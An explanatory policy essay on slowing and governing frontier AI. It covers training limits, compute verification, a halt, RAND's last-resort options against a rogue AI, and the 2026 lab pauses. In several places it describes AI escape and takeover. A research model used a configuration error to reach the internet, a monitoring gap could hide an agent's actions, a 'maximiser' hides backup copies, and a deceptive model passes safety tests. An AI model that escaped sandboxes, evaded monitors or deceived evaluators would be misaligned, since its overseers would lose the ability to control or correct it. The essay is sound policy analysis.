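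OpenAI's leaders think even alignment might not be enough. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without those details, the proposal is closer to a statement of principle than a defence.

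### Limits on training and automated research

Limits on using AI for AI research interrupt a later stage, when a system becomes far more capable than everyone else. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He would exempt safety work.

Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time such rules would gain. A 60–90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay the two by about two and four weeks. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.)

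The six-week delay achieves so little because research on everything else continues during it, while a waiting period applies again to each new model. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and nobody has observed such a policy. The estimate for the long wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks the six-week figure is probably slightly too low.

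One proposal is to cap the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. His approach targets the danger more directly, but it relies on tests that a deceptive model might pass. A cap is cruder, but inspectors can check it by counting chips, without having to trust a model's answers.

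### Verifying large computing clusters

Any limit on training is weak if developers can secretly ignore it. The biggest clusters are hard to hide because the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes limiting the scale of training, with chip tracking to help verify compliance. US lawmakers are negotiating over a more modest measure that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

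Verification gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model needs 27,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year. After three years, a developer could train the same model in the same time on 1,000 chips, so inspectors would have to track much smaller clusters. Agreements could also restrict efficiency research, but inspectors would find it much harder to monitor than chip clusters.

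Inspecting clusters would do little about a rogue population. Each agent in Palisade's four-machine chain needed only one data-centre chip, and people own very large numbers of these chips for ordinary reasons.

### A halt to development

A full halt would prevent a maximiser from being built, if nobody has built one yet and everyone complies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the default path has a high likelihood of catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, also produced the proposed agreement on training, which would let people keep using current, safe AI systems. A halt also has support outside the research community. More than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter on a superintelligence moratorium when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

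Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

The main weakness of a halt is that one determined holdout could undo it. A halt also wouldn't remove rogue agents already running on existing models. It would stop them from upgrading to better models, but defenders' models would stop improving too.

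### Why removal after escape is a weak plan

Removing ordinary agents can keep their population small even if many attempts fail, but defenders who fail once against a maximiser may not get another chance. Since a maximiser has reason to wait until it expects to win, defenders would mostly face it after it had judged their plan inadequate. They should not rely on that judgement being wrong, although it might be.

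Removal also has to be complete. Suppose a system has placed 100 backup copies and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and on average five copies survive. Five ordinary agents would need a long time to rebuild a population, but even one surviving copy of a maximiser would be as intelligent as before once it had enough hardware, and it would have more information about its opponents.

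The most detailed assessment of last-resort options is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND. Vermeer considers measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumes the rogue AI is spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

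| Option | Intended effect | Costs | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power supplies | Massive damage to power, communications and computing, with a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and the AI might recover better than people do |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can't spread or coordinate | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, infrastructure and military systems | The internet has no central switch, and the AI would still have to be removed |
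| "Digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up computing power | The rogue AI runs short of hardware | Lost computing power, and programs that may be hard to get rid of afterwards | The rogue AI might adapt faster |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Defensive systems find and delete copies | A second powerful AI that people might fail to control | Restraints that keep it safe may also make it too weak |

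The nuclear option looks particularly unpromising. Each explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse inside it tenfold, and nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do without trying them. The explosions would also look like a nuclear first strike to other governments.

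Shutting down the internet's address system, which translates website names into the numbers computers use, looks much easier than physically disconnecting the network. Twelve organisations run the system's central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. But if the address system were shut down, stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names at all.

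Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. Their biggest advantage is that defenders could give them whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to gather hardware from many places. This offers reasonable hope against a population, but less against a maximiser, which by assumption has overcome better-resourced opponents.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that prevention therefore matters most, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His scenario is a worst case for both threats because it combines the wide spread of a rogue population with an ability close to the maximiser's. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would probably be the sensible response to ordinary rogue agents.

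Some writers still think stronger defences are worth attempting. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, they would also be protected from a company or state that used an obedient one to seize power. Open-weight models would no longer threaten human existence either. The potential benefit is large enough to justify some research, even if the chance of success is low.

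### The open letter and the pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. By early September, the statement had 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

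The title of the Axios article refers to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 1. Racing while the other slows is worth 4, and slowing while the other races is worth 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. Trustworthy monitoring and penalties could change this, which is why the signatories asked for tools before asking anyone to slow down.

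The companies have since slowed down a little on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October.

OpenAI spent those 11 days finding and fixing ways out of its sandboxes, which helps against the first step of the population model. But the repairs may be incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training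 after security overhaul* (2026).

At the start of December, Anthropic was still delaying pretraining of its next model, which it has postponed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Its 14-day rule bars capability research with any new model that advances the frontier, and it has paused the general release of new advanced models.

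Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. By Lifland's estimate, the delay gains only a few days, so its main value may be as practice and in giving security staff time to catch up.

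The tools that the letter asked for still don't exist. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has backed outside evaluators inside AI companies, but no binding system sets the pace of development.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits in medicine and elsewhere are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

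The most common objection concerns China, and it may be weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait for much of the material they learn from. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true gap. Restrictions on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

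Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Both views could be right, since the first concerns a short slowdown. An agreement may be difficult to reach. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

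In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should become more resilient to whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict its pace. This suits the population threat, where resilience means patched systems and quick recovery, but it is a poor answer to a maximiser because nobody can recover from a permanent loss of control.

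Slowing down may also be politically unrealistic. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 US experts in early 2025 to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts had limited optimism about most of them and became more sceptical over three rounds. That was before the July attack and before the heads of the leading companies asked for legislation, so their answers might be different now.

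### Measures that help with both threats, and measures that conflict

| Measure | Against a rogue population | Against a single maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Blocks one route out of human control | Makes it harder to place backup copies |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Could find security gaps and ignored warnings | Could find signs of a hidden goal, though it may deceive them too |
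| Customer and payment checks | Raise the cost of each copy | Little effect while its developer pays for its hardware |
| Verifying large clusters | Little effect on agents that need a chip or two | Makes limits on training enforceable |
| Widespread defensive AI | Speeds up patching and removal | Helps if the defenders are loyal, but gives a disloyal system access everywhere |
| Halting development | Stops upgrades for agents and defenders alike | Prevents it, if everyone complies |

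Protecting model weights and admitting outside evaluators are the easiest measures to recommend because they help with both threats, so people don't have to know which is closer. The two measures can conflict, since an intruder could steal the account of any outsider with deep access, but companies already manage that risk with their own staff.

Slower progress gives people more time to align powerful AIs and patch vulnerable systems. But if open-weight developers kept going while closed ones paused, the gap between them would shrink, and defenders would lose some of their advantage over rogue agents. Going by ChinaTalk's argument, the loss would be limited, because some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that learn from American ones.

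The two threat models conflict most sharply over what to switch off in an emergency. In the Washington exercise, players shut down every AI system and lost the ones that might have helped them. Shutting down the internet would similarly leave people to organise the removal of a rogue AI without it. Keeping defensive AI running usually makes sense against a rogue population, but if the threat is a single maximiser, the defensive AI could be the maximiser or copies of it, and leaving it on could be disastrous.

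Officials may have to choose an intervention before they know which threat they face. They would have better options if hospitals, power companies and security teams already used unrelated models from several developers, on systems that operators could isolate from one another. Officials could then shut down the suspect model everywhere and leave the others running.
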